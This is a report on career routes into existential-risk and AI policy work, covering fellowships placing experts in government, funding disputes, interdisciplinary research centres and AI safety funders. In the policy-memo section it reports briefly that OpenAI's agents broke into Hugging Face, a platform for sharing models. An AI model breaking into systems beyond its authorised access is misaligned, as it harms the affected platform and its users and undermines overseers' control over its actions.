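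The table compares the three programmes. Horizon's cohort size comes from a job advertisement by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and TechCongress's comes from its own *Where They're Serving*.

| Programme | Where fellows work | Recent intake | What earlier fellows did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks | 35 in 2026, after more than 80 since 2022 | Over 90% took full-time jobs in policy or government |
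| TechCongress | Congress | 15 in 2026 | 35 of 130 became congressional staff |
| Talos | Mostly think tanks and other policy groups | About 50 a year | 58 of 83 took jobs in AI policy or safety |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the programmes. TechCongress counts only people who joined the staff of Congress, so it leaves out fellows who moved to federal agencies. Its share is also low because offices lack money. Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of the fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. All three programmes published their own figures and, like the research fellowships, have no comparison group. One reader of the Talos appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce existential risk from AI than the people their employers would otherwise have hired.

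### Ethics rules for staff with an outside salary

A Senate office may take on a fellow paid from outside the Senate only if the senator decides that the programme mainly serves the fellow's education. But offices also need the labour. Khan describes the TechCongress fellowship as "a master's in Congress", which fits the rule well, but TechCongress also says that its fellows do much the same work as other staff.

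The Senate office has to report the fellow's outside pay at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end, according to a guide from the Senate Ethics Committee (2021). For anyone who will work full time for more than 90 days, it also has to file an agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Fellows whose salary is above a threshold ($132,552 in 2021) must disclose their finances.

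Both chambers of Congress forbid fellows to work on matters that would benefit their sponsor, but they have enforced this poorly. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared the Senate's files with a list of past AAAS fellows for its report *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Of the 26 who worked in the Senate in 2017–18, only half had submitted both required forms. The House collected no such forms. Even a complete form might not reveal much, because nonprofits that paid fellows didn't have to say who had given them the money.

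Federal agencies can instead borrow employees from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The employer can keep paying the salary, and the government sometimes reimburses the employer. For example, Georgetown paid Buchanan while he was at the White House, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

### The dispute over donor-funded fellows

In October 2023 the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* started a public dispute about these programmes. Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and that they were already involved in negotiations over AI law. Open Philanthropy's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that fellows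 with links to the foundation would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from more immediate rules for technology companies.

Bordelon's second article, in December, was about commercial influence. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35% of the money for the six AAAS fellows in Wagstaff's group. A former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft and OpenAI had proposed the group and helped raise the money. Horizon had given it $150,000. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said most people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

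The programmes replied that donors have no say over who becomes a fellow or what the fellow does. AAAS said the companies could not choose fellows or their offices. Zwetsloot said Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from anyone who wants a particular policy in return. One of its early fellows helped run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests, work with no obvious link to a donor's views about AI. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden said the senator sets his office's direction on technology, and that offices need fellows because they have too little money for staff.

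These are good answers to the charge that donors give fellows instructions, but they don't fully address the concern that a donor can affect which experts are available. A senator who wants an AI specialist without paying for one chooses from people whom Horizon or a similar group has already selected. If most of them worried about extinction, the office could pick freely and still end up with someone who did. Horizon says it doesn't screen for ideology. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. A survey of the fellows would help settle the point, but nobody seems to have done one.

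Defenders also point out that outside groups have paid for congressional fellows for decades. This history makes the practice less sinister, but the missing forms from 2017–18 suggest that Congress was never very good at supervising it. AAAS's main programme gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits, so it is not a close precedent for six fellows with funding from AI companies. The Senate's rule is hard to apply to Open Philanthropy. As POGO quotes it, the rule concerns the interests of the "company or industry" that provides the money, and a foundation with a moral aim is not a company or an industry. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so his foundation's concerns and his financial interests were not entirely separate. In 2025 he transferred the stake to his charity, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million.

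The dispute became more partisan in 2024. That summer Cruz asked four agencies whether they had used staff paid by outside organizations to carry out Biden's order on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, accused large technology companies of influencing AI policy "from the inside". It treated Moskovitz's grants as part of the same effort, although the foundation and the companies had different aims. Cruz's point about secrecy was stronger, because agencies did not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office. He later asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the British group GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

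By the time of the Washington Examiner's first article, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The article noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. Many people in effective altruism support limits on chip exports to China, but so do many national security conservatives, and Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. In 2026 the same newspaper reported that some people saw a conflict of interest in Buchanan's appointment, because Open Philanthropy had funded nearly all of CSET and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which supported the limits on chip exports. It added that these ties did not mean donors had dictated Buchanan's views. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and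 answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

Congress could avoid much of this by paying for its own experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Bordelon that fellows typically leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds lasting knowledge. In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, advertised for a fellow to work only on AI in his office. Irwin found no other House member who had directly recruited someone for that purpose.

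### Jobs in government AI bodies

Some governments also hire researchers directly to test AI models and write rules for them. The UK's AI Security Institute advertises for research scientists with experience of large machine-learning models, and values people who have worked with policy experts, ethicists or security specialists. One such advertisement offered a salary of £85,000 and a pension contribution of £24,624. For other technical posts, the institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary, and at least one post is outside the civil service's normal pay framework for digital specialists, according to another of its advertisements. This helps the institute compete, but a leading AI company can still pay an experienced researcher several times as much.

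The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or a permanent right to live in the UK. Security vetting adds a residence requirement, usually at least two recent years in the UK for the two lower levels and ten years for the highest. For its *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* role, the institute asks for the two-year level and a willingness to go through the highest one. A Canadian machine-learning researcher could therefore get a visa for one job at the institute and be ineligible for another.

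In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models. Federal agencies normally reserve permanent civil service jobs for US citizens. A fellowship can be another way into the department, which has hosted Horizon fellows. The EU's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so it needs lawyers and policy specialists as well as engineers. It has hired many of them on fixed-term contracts at the European Commission's ordinary pay rates. Applicants generally need EU citizenship, which is why Talos strongly prefers fellows who have it.

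Elections affect these jobs to different degrees. The Trump administration renamed the American centre, which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and changed its priorities in 2025. In the House, the majority party hires most committee staff, so an election that changes the majority can change who advises the committees on AI. British civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes, but ministers can still redirect their work. In 2025, ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in the British institute's name and gave more attention to crime and national security. People interested mainly in extinction risk can expect to spend some years on other problems that the current government considers more urgent.

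### From a research finding to policy advice

Suppose a laboratory tests a new AI model and finds that it can guide beginners through seven of the ten steps needed to grow a dangerous virus, up from two for last year's model. A scientific paper would describe the method, give the margin of error and perhaps call for more research. An official who read it would learn that the danger is growing, but not what to do about it.

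A policy adviser looks for a decision that somebody has the power to make. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that Congress require developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security on their tests for dual-use capabilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It also recommends that Congress assign particular agencies to coordinate the response to new threats. The paper gives its recommendations before explaining the problem, and each one specifies who should act and how.

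A memo on the virus test could follow the same order. It might begin by recommending that Congress require any developer whose model completes more than five of the steps to notify the bureau within a week. Two or three sentences would then explain the test and compare the two models. The writer would also need to estimate the cost and answer the companies' likely objection that a report could expose trade secrets. Because the bureau can't pass a new law, a version for it would start with whether existing law already lets it demand the information.

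The hardest choice is how to handle the uncertainty. Completing seven steps in a test doesn't prove that a beginner would succeed in a real laboratory. Bliss's interviewees found that officials dislike hearing every doubt, but this one affects which measure makes sense. A duty to report imposes a fairly small burden and Congress can repeal it, so it may be justified even if the danger turns out to be small. A ban on the model would need much stronger evidence. The memo should therefore state this doubt next to the recommendation, while most statistical details can go in an appendix.

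Even good advice may have to wait for a legislator who wants it. At the end of June 2026, Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring the leading AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irwin wrote in October that no other bill would have forced the company to disclose the attack. Moran's bill resembles the federation's proposal, but his office may not have used it, and advisers can rarely prove that their memo led to a law.

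## From science, philosophy and social science into university centres

An official who writes a memo about volcanoes or engineered viruses relies on other people's research, often done at a university. Physics Today describes CSER in Cambridge and XLab in Chicago as two of only a handful of centres that work on several existential risks at once. Their teams include physicists, epidemiologists, economists and political scientists, who have to work out which methods from their own subjects still apply.

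### What five kinds of training contribute

Daniel Holz, XLab's founder, had made a series of discoveries in astrophysics when he fell into what he called "a postpartum depression of sorts". He told Rivka Galchen of The New Yorker that he had wanted to do something that felt relevant, and he came up with an undergraduate course called Are We Doomed?

Holz believes that cosmologists, who are used to thinking about the size and age of the universe, have an unusual view of humanity's fragility. Besides this outlook, physicists have skills that apply directly. Working out how smoke from burning cities would cool the climate is largely a physics problem, and students at XLab have studied the effects of nuclear winter. A physics degree includes very little about how people and governments behave, so it helps that Holz teaches the course with James Evans, a sociologist, and that they invite outside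 specialists to speak. Holz also kept his professorship and his astrophysics group, so he could take up a new subject without risking his career.

Stephen Luby, the Stanford physician who is working on the methane bioreactor, comes from public health. People in that field look for ways to protect a whole population before people fall ill, and he seems to approach famine after a catastrophe in the same way. His medical training helps less with the bioreactor itself, because he told Physics Today that it needs to be "efficient and profitable", which is mostly a matter for engineers and economists. Profit matters because a plant that makes money in ordinary years is more likely to be running when crops fail. Luby also co-founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which offered students ten-week mentored research projects in summer 2026.

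Lara Mani's method needed little change when she moved into existential-risk research. She studied geological hazards, worked as a geotechnical engineer and took a master's in volcanology in France. For her doctorate at Plymouth, she designed a video game to teach people on the Caribbean island of St Vincent about their volcano. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020), she says that people who work on disasters often use such creative outreach with very little evidence that it works. She therefore tested whether the game held players' interest and whether they later remembered what they had learned.

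At CSER she set out to do the same for Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. She wanted to know whether it got participants talking about AI safety and whether it affected their later decisions. She did not know the existential-risk literature and found it overwhelming at first, so she started a reading group at the centre to get through it.

Mani has also kept working on volcanoes. In 2022 she and the volcanologist Mike Cassidy argued in the journal Nature that the world was "woefully underprepared" for a massive eruption, as CSER reported. They put the chance of one in the next hundred years at about one in six. That estimate comes from geological evidence, the traces of past eruptions in ice cores. But ice cores can't show how an eruption would affect modern supply chains and food prices, so a volcanologist needs help from other disciplines to judge how bad it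 would be.

SJ Beard, a moral philosopher, had more to relearn. Their doctorate at the London School of Economics was on the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit and on population ethics, which concerns how to value lives that may or may not come to exist. In a profile for CSER, Beard calls the doctorate "almost entirely theoretical". They had also worked in British policy and politics, and believed their philosophy would have value only if they could apply it to real cases.

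Philosophers can help with cost-benefit analysis. If a government discounts future harms by 3% a year, a death in 200 years counts for about 1/370 of a death today, so preventing a distant catastrophe hardly seems worth paying for. Beard's training helps with asking whether a life should count for less merely because it comes later, but not much with estimating how likely the catastrophe is or how it might unfold. Beard therefore studied methods for assessing global catastrophic risks and worked on new ones for exploring possible human futures.

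Historians and political scientists often compare cases, as Matthijs Maas did when he used nuclear nonproliferation to think about arms control for AI. Someone who knows how states negotiated past treaties can quickly spot an unworkable proposal. But AI software is far easier to copy than enriched uranium, and a political scientist has to learn enough about the technology to see where the comparison fails. Effective Thesis' *Existential and global catastrophic risks*, a guide for students choosing a research topic, suggests studying how past civilisations collapsed. Every collapse historians can study left survivors, though, so these cases probably reveal more about recovery than about extinction.

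### What Cambridge looked for in 2015

In March 2015, CSER (2015) advertised for up to four full-time postdoctoral researchers (people on temporary research contracts after a doctorate) to work on a project called Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk. Applicants could propose their own research or join one of several subprojects that already had senior academics attached.

| Subproject | Senior academics | Disciplines sought |
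|---|---|---|
| Ethics and evaluation of extreme technological risk | Partha Dasgupta | Philosophy and economics |
| Horizon-scanning, or spotting new dangers early | William Sutherland | Zoology, ecology, conservation, psychology, and science and technology studies |
| Responsible innovation | Robert Doubleday and Martin Rees | Science and technology studies, geography, philosophy of science, and technical fields such as AI and virology |

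Zoologists were useful to a project on new technology because conservation researchers already had organised ways of looking for threats, and part of the job was to find out how far these would work for technology. The ethics subproject aimed to develop a version of cost-benefit analysis that could cope with extreme risks. As the discounting example suggests, this needed both economists' models and philosophers' arguments.

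These subprojects gave applicants a fairly clear idea of where they might fit. Applicants who proposed their own topics were less able to tell, because the centre might have nobody who knew their subject well enough to supervise them. A new postdoc in an ordinary laboratory learns from a senior researcher who does similar work, but one at a mixed centre may have to devise a research programme alone, or end up as the resident specialist on other people's projects.

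CSER has since asked for more breadth. Its later advertisement, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, accepted doctorates in subjects from engineering to anthropology, but wanted candidates to have a research agenda "that stretches beyond their specialist interests". When CSER advertised for an assistant professor, it listed skills that a volcanologist, an economist or a political scientist could have, such as risk assessment, modelling complex systems and running scenario exercises. The change suggests that the centre now sees itself as having its own methods, whereas in 2015 it mostly borrowed them from other departments.

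### Working without a department

In most universities, departments control permanent academic posts and hire people to teach and study their own subjects. Existential risk usually has no department. According to the University of Cambridge (2015), CSER was part of a humanities research centre in October 2015, although it was recruiting for work that suited ecologists and computer scientists as well as philosophers.

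People who come to such a centre from a doctorate therefore usually start on a fixed-term contract. CSER's *Postdoctoral researcher* describes the ethics post as part of a two-year project, and its *We're hiring!* (2018) offered a nine-month horizon-scanning post. Academic recruitment is slow, so anyone who took the nine-month post would have had to start looking for the next job almost at once.

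The next job often depends on people from a single discipline. Geology journals send papers to geologists for review, and geology departments ask geologists to judge candidates for a lectureship. These geologists may respect a paper on whether a role-playing game changes people's minds about AI, but they can't easily tell how good it is. Mani had this problem before she joined CSER. She finished her doctorate as an interdisciplinary researcher who "wasn't quite sure" where she fitted in the academic world, and she went back to industry while she looked for an opening.

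Promotion can be just as awkward, since candidates can't easily prepare for it when the criteria are unclear. Klein (2017) cites a survey, conducted for a 2004 report, in which provosts, who oversee academic affairs at American universities, ranked promotion first among five major obstacles to interdisciplinary research on their campuses. By 2015, according to another report she cites, most universities still lacked full and explicit criteria for judging research done by teams from several fields.

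Beard described this life in a 2017 interview with the blog Talking Humanities. They were a postdoc at CSER and had chosen to have a family without waiting for a permanent job. While colleagues wondered when they could settle somewhere, Beard decided to fit work around home, which meant travelling three hours each way to Cambridge. Beard wrote at home two days a week, so a normal five-day week would have meant about 18 hours of travel. They used that time to read and think, and saved meetings and joint work for the days in the office.

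Beard clearly enjoyed the work. Their boss was a famous economist, presumably Dasgupta, and their closest collaborator was a lawyer. Beard spent their days talking to engineers about geoengineering, ecologists about species loss and civil servants about cost-benefit analysis. They had also won a place on a BBC scheme for young researchers and were standing for Parliament in that year's general election, because they thought politicians paid too little attention to the long term.

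Beard eventually rose to become the centre's academic programme manager and a senior research associate. Mani is now an assistant research professor there, according to the University of Cambridge page *Dr Lara Mani*. Both examples are encouraging, but they come from people who stayed at the centre. In the CSER profile, Beard says there is "nowhere else on earth" they could feel fulfilled as a researcher. Someone who feels this way has few alternatives if their contract isn't renewed.

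### How much crossing disciplines costs

Nobody seems to have tracked the careers of former postdocs at existential-risk centres, so the best evidence comes from studies of academics in general. The disadvantage of changing subject early in a career seems to be small. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme. The study measured the distance between subjects by comparing the words in published abstracts.

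Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, an average change of subject was associated with a chance of admission 0.8 percentage points lower, a relative drop of 5.3% given the overall rate of 15%. The average change was modest, about as far as from physics to astronomy. If the drop is proportional to distance, a move from psychology to neuroscience, roughly twice as far, would lower the chance by about 1.7 points.

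Finishing the doctorate seems to be more of a problem. At any given time, students who had made a change of subject of average size were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than those who had stayed in their subject. They published about as much and were cited about as often. Xiang and colleagues can't say that changing subject caused the lower rate, since a taste for novelty might lead people both to switch and to drop out.

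They also found some evidence that a reference from someone who had published in the new field removes about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. This result was statistically significant on two of their measures of distance but not on the main one. Still, a philosopher applying for a doctorate in epidemiology would do well to work with an epidemiologist first.

For people who already have a doctorate, the more relevant hurdle is getting a faculty post. In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and went on to tenure-track jobs (posts that can become permanent) at 355 US universities. They scored each person's doctoral research from 0 to 1 by how widely it ranged across fields. In four of the five broad fields they examined, all except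 mathematics and computing, an extra 0.1 on this scale was associated with 10.5% to 13.1% lower odds of a job at a top-5% university. For someone with a 5% chance, 11% lower odds would mean a chance of about 4.5%.

Most of this penalty fell on people who took jobs in the field of their doctorate. For people who changed fields, wide-ranging research made little or no difference to their chance of a top job, and in the social sciences and the life and earth sciences it slightly helped those who moved to a distant field. A geographer with papers on pandemics might do better to apply to a school of public health than to another geography department. However, the data included only people who had found a tenure-track job, so the results don't show how many wide-ranging researchers failed to get one. The five fields also exclude the humanities, so the study has little bearing on someone like Beard.

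The most worrying result is that highly interdisciplinary biomedical researchers tended to stop publishing sooner. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who received biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They measured how interdisciplinary each person was by the share of references in their early papers that came from outside the main discipline. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing by the eighth year. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, from the 10th to the 75th percentile, it took more than 20 years for half to stop.

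Quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because more interdisciplinary papers were less likely to be among the least-cited quarter. Most people who stopped did so early, around the time when researchers look for faculty jobs and then face a tenure decision. The least interdisciplinary quarter of researchers also stopped sooner than those in the middle, so a researcher can apparently be too narrow as well.

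Existential-risk researchers often cite work from several distant subjects, which might put them nearer the extreme group than the middle. But Berkes and colleagues counted a career as over when someone had published nothing for five years. A CSER postdoc who stopped publishing to run a government's pandemic planning would fit that definition, although the centre would probably see the move as a success. The publication records also came from a biomedical database, so people who moved to other kinds of journal may have appeared to stop publishing.

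Grants are the other place where researchers expect a penalty. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals to Australia's main scheme for basic research over five years. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 codes for research fields and say what percentage of the project belonged to each. Using a formula that ecologists developed to measure the diversity of species, the team turned these answers into a distance, d, from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even mix of very different ones. Their fitted curve was:

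chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

This gives a 20.5% chance for a proposal in one field, 17.4% for one halfway along the scale and 14.7% for the most mixed, which is more than a quarter below the single-field figure. The pattern held after the team allowed for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university.

It is harder to say why interdisciplinary proposals are funded less often. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer argues that reviewers from a single discipline may be unable to judge how a project will combine several. A volcanologist can check the geology in a proposal and an economist can check the costs, but perhaps neither can tell whether the two parts will fit together. Bromham and colleagues think this is possible, but they add that interdisciplinary proposals may be weaker on average. Their data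 can't distinguish between the two explanations.

British data are more encouraging about the long run. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) uses 44,419 grants from the UK's seven research councils, each of which covers a group of disciplines, to compare researchers funded by at least two councils with those funded by only one. In 958 pairs with similar grants and universities, the cross-council researchers published about as much but received fewer citations. In 709 pairs matched on their records from 2006 to 2010 and followed until 2018, the cross-council researchers went on to win more and larger grants.

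Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals, so their results don't contradict the Australian ones. Interdisciplinary researchers may be rejected more often but also apply more often. Everyone in the comparison had won at least one grant, whereas a new postdoc may never win one.

Research on established scientists has found that their work has less impact the further they move from their previous subject. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of that research, praises the data but raises late rewards as a possible alternative explanation. Late rewards may be worth waiting for in a secure job, but they are little use to someone on a nine-month contract.

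These studies could understate or overstate the career danger of choosing an existential-risk centre over a department. They compare people who mix established fields and can usually return to one of them, so they may understate the danger of moving into a subject that has no department. But a centre such as CSER wants people who cross disciplines and has its own criteria for judging them, so the disadvantages found in the studies may matter less while someone works there than when they apply elsewhere.

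### Degrees at Cambridge and courses at Chicago

CSER has begun to train its own researchers. In 2025 it launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience, open to graduates of any subject who can explain how their earlier studies prepared them, according to Prospects' *Global Risk and Resilience*. The first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics.

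The course covers what drives global risks, what makes them worse and what governments can realistically do about them. The University of Cambridge says the course also teaches students to judge research on events that have never happened, and to recognise irresponsible work on the subject. This could help a physician or a mathematician, who would otherwise have to learn these skills in a reading group, as Mani did.

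CSER says in *About the Mphil* that it wants both to train future researchers and to produce well-informed partners in policy and industry. The first class seems to have done more for the second aim. Shortly before the students graduated in July 2026, Physics Today reported that they were moving into jobs in finance, the civil service, think tanks and elsewhere. Some were interested in a doctorate, but there are no figures for how many went into research, and one class is limited evidence about the degree.

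Cambridge's doctorate in the same subject starts in October 2027, and applications for the first intake close on 8 December 2026. It takes three to four years full time, or up to seven part time. Cambridge expects students to attend a weekly seminar where researchers discuss unfinished work, and to present their own research every year. They will agree a topic with CSER and have a supervisor there. Until now, a master's student who wanted to stay for a doctorate had to apply to an existing faculty and reframe a question about catastrophe as one about philosophy, geography or another established subject.

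The University of Cambridge says that graduates of its doctorate will be "uniquely qualified" and lists careers in government, consulting, journalism and international organisations, as well as academic jobs. The course has no students yet, so this is a prediction. Even the fastest students will not finish before 2030, which is a long time to wait if forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon are right.

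Chicago does not yet offer a degree, though XLab plans to eventually. Its best-known course is Are We Doomed?, which Holz and Evans first taught online in 2021 and repeated in early 2024. The class met once a week for nearly three hours, with at least one hour of discussion, according to UChicago News. Because the course has no department of its own, the syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024), lists four course codes, including one for astronomy and one for sociology.

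The course is an introduction and doesn't train researchers. For the final project in 2021, students made objects from an imagined future, such as a recipe for clean water and plans for doomsday bunkers. In 2024 one group designed a board game in which players survive disasters and try to become a spacefaring civilisation. The University of Chicago Magazine called the course a proving ground for XLab, which Holz intended for students going into any career. He found it hard to inform students without leaving them in despair.

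XLab's ten-week summer fellowship comes closer to research training. More than 100 students have taken part. In 2026 fellows received $10,000, a room and meals. They chose their own research questions, and XLab staff helped them find a specialist adviser. Each fellow was supposed to finish a substantial piece of writing, such as a journal article, by the end. The fellowship was open only to people who could already work legally in the United States, which would rule out many potential Cambridge applicants.

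The fellowship has also become narrower. For 2025 the University of Chicago listed natural and engineered pathogens, climate migration and weak infrastructure alongside AI and nuclear weapons. In 2026 the programme took only projects on AI safety and security, nuclear security, or both, so a student like Mani would have struggled to fit in. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* records that two grants worth $380,800 had come through a scheme for work on the risks of very powerful AI. The money may have encouraged the change, although it wouldn't explain why nuclear security stayed. The change is odd because the lab's founder says students don't want to be told to pick a single threat.

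### A separate discipline or an established one

Holz told Physics Today that his ultimate goal is "to create a new discipline that holistically addresses existential threats". He argues that the threats interact. He says people who worry about AI usually worry about it in combination with something else, such as the command of nuclear weapons or the spread of false information. An expert on nuclear strategy and an expert on machine learning could each do good work and still miss a danger that arises only when a government connects machine learning to nuclear weapons.

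Beard's recent work supports a similar case. They now think less about particular hazards and more about what makes societies vulnerable to many of them, such as complicated supply chains and dependence on a few crops. An agronomist, an economist and an engineer could each study part of this, but the whole problem would not normally belong to any of their departments. A separate discipline could cover such questions and have its own journals, permanent posts, and reviewers who know how to judge a project that combines several methods.

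A discipline of global risk would also change who counts as an outsider. Xiang and colleagues measured how far applicants had moved from their previous subject. Nearly every applicant to a doctorate on global risk will have changed subject, at least until the master's produces enough applicants. Admissions staff would have less reason to prefer people with a matching degree, and the course could be designed for students with very different knowledge.

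One reason to stay in an established subject is that other specialists can check the work. Other volcanologists can tell whether one in six is a sensible estimate for a massive eruption, because they know the ice-core records and their gaps. Someone with a general training in catastrophe might have to take the number on trust. A small discipline could also become inward-looking if the same few people taught the courses, reviewed the papers and hired the graduates. Ahmed and colleagues have made that complaint about AI safety. Cambridge teaches students a range of perspectives to guard against this, and CSER employs at least one critic of the field, Tom Hobson, but neither replaces reviewers with no stake in the subject.

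A post in an established discipline can also offer more job security. Cassidy, who wrote the Nature article with Mani, is an associate professor of earth and environmental science at Birmingham, a research affiliate of CSER and the co-founder of a charity devoted to volcanic risk. He can work on global catastrophes while teaching geology, and a university would still need geologists if interest in existential risk faded. This security has practical value because existential-risk centres can close, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did in 2024.

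Berkes and colleagues offer some support for starting in one discipline. In their data, researchers who did so tended to broaden over time, while those who started out most interdisciplinary often left research. People who broadened later gained slightly less from interdisciplinary papers than those who had always worked across disciplines, but this seems a small disadvantage compared with the benefit of a much longer career. The pattern doesn't prove that starting in one discipline keeps people in research, since those who choose a conventional doctorate may differ in other ways.

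Most people who want an academic career are probably safer, for now, doing a doctorate in an established subject on a question that matters for existential risk, with an adviser or referee from one of the centres. Effective Thesis sorts its suggested topics by degree so that a student of biology, economics or sociology can find a question their own department might accept. The Cambridge master's makes more sense for someone who already has a discipline and wants a year to learn about catastrophe, or who plans to join the civil service and doesn't need an academic job.

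Taking a doctorate in existential risk is riskier than moving into the field from a secure post. Holz, Luby and Cassidy all had such posts in older subjects, so none of them had to persuade a hiring panel that existential risk was a real subject. Cambridge's first doctoral students in the field will have to do so in about 2030 or 2031. A few more universities may have centres that would hire them by then, but if CSER is the main employer of its own graduates, even a small class each year will soon produce more graduates than there are jobs.

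## How posts are paid for, and what happens when the money or the host goes

The job prospects of Cambridge's graduates will depend partly on a few foundations. Outside companies and government, most posts in existential-risk research run on soft money, meaning grants that fund a post only while they last. A researcher who does good work can still lose the job because a donor goes bankrupt or a university no longer wants to host the centre.

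### From donor to salary

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the field's largest donors, rely on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving to decide which organisations to support. The grantmakers usually seek out promising organisations instead of waiting for applications. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The money goes to the organisation, which hires staff and decides what to pay them and for how long.

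The biggest grants now cover several years. In 2026 grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Most employers work with far less. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists about $3 million in general support for GovAI in February 2025. General support is especially useful to an employer because it can pay for any post, while a project grant pays only for the agreed work.

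Jobs are often shorter than the grants that pay for them. An institute that wins a two-year grant and takes six months to recruit someone can promise only 18 months' pay. If it has to apply for renewal six months before the money runs out, the new researcher has a year to produce something the funder can judge. An institute with savings or a second funder can offer a longer contract, so both are worth asking about.

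When a research post is at a university, the university receives the grant and employs the researcher under its own rules. According to Sandberg, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave people two- or three-year contracts because it was practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford. He guesses that about 30% were offered an extension. The short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people, but most of its hires could expect to be looking for work again within three years.

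### The main funders and their shares

The best overview of donors to AI safety is *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of eleven grantmakers for people seeking funding or looking to donate. Many of its figures are rough estimates from public information. The table gives the figures for seven of the funders, with average grants calculated from the totals.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
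|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Unknown | Unknown | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | Unknown | Unknown | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | $6 million |
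| OpenAI Foundation | None | None | None | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the eleven funders' money in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026 if the forecasts are right. Its own total for 2025 is lower, at $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which would make its share about 70%. The 2026 share is less certain because the forecast for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, doubles what it seems to have directed in the first half of the year. Some money also appears twice in the digest because Coefficient Giving funds some of the smaller grantmakers.

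These shares cover only donated money, so they exclude spending on safety teams at AI companies and on government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They still matter to an independent nonprofit because, if Coefficient Giving turns it down, all the other donors together may have less than half as much to give.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also depended on one person, Jaan Tallinn. In 2025 it expected to distribute $34.92 million of his money with the help of twelve advisers, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Its method, the S-process, can combine money from several funders. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one has $3 million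 to give and another has $1 million, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 towards a $100,000 project.

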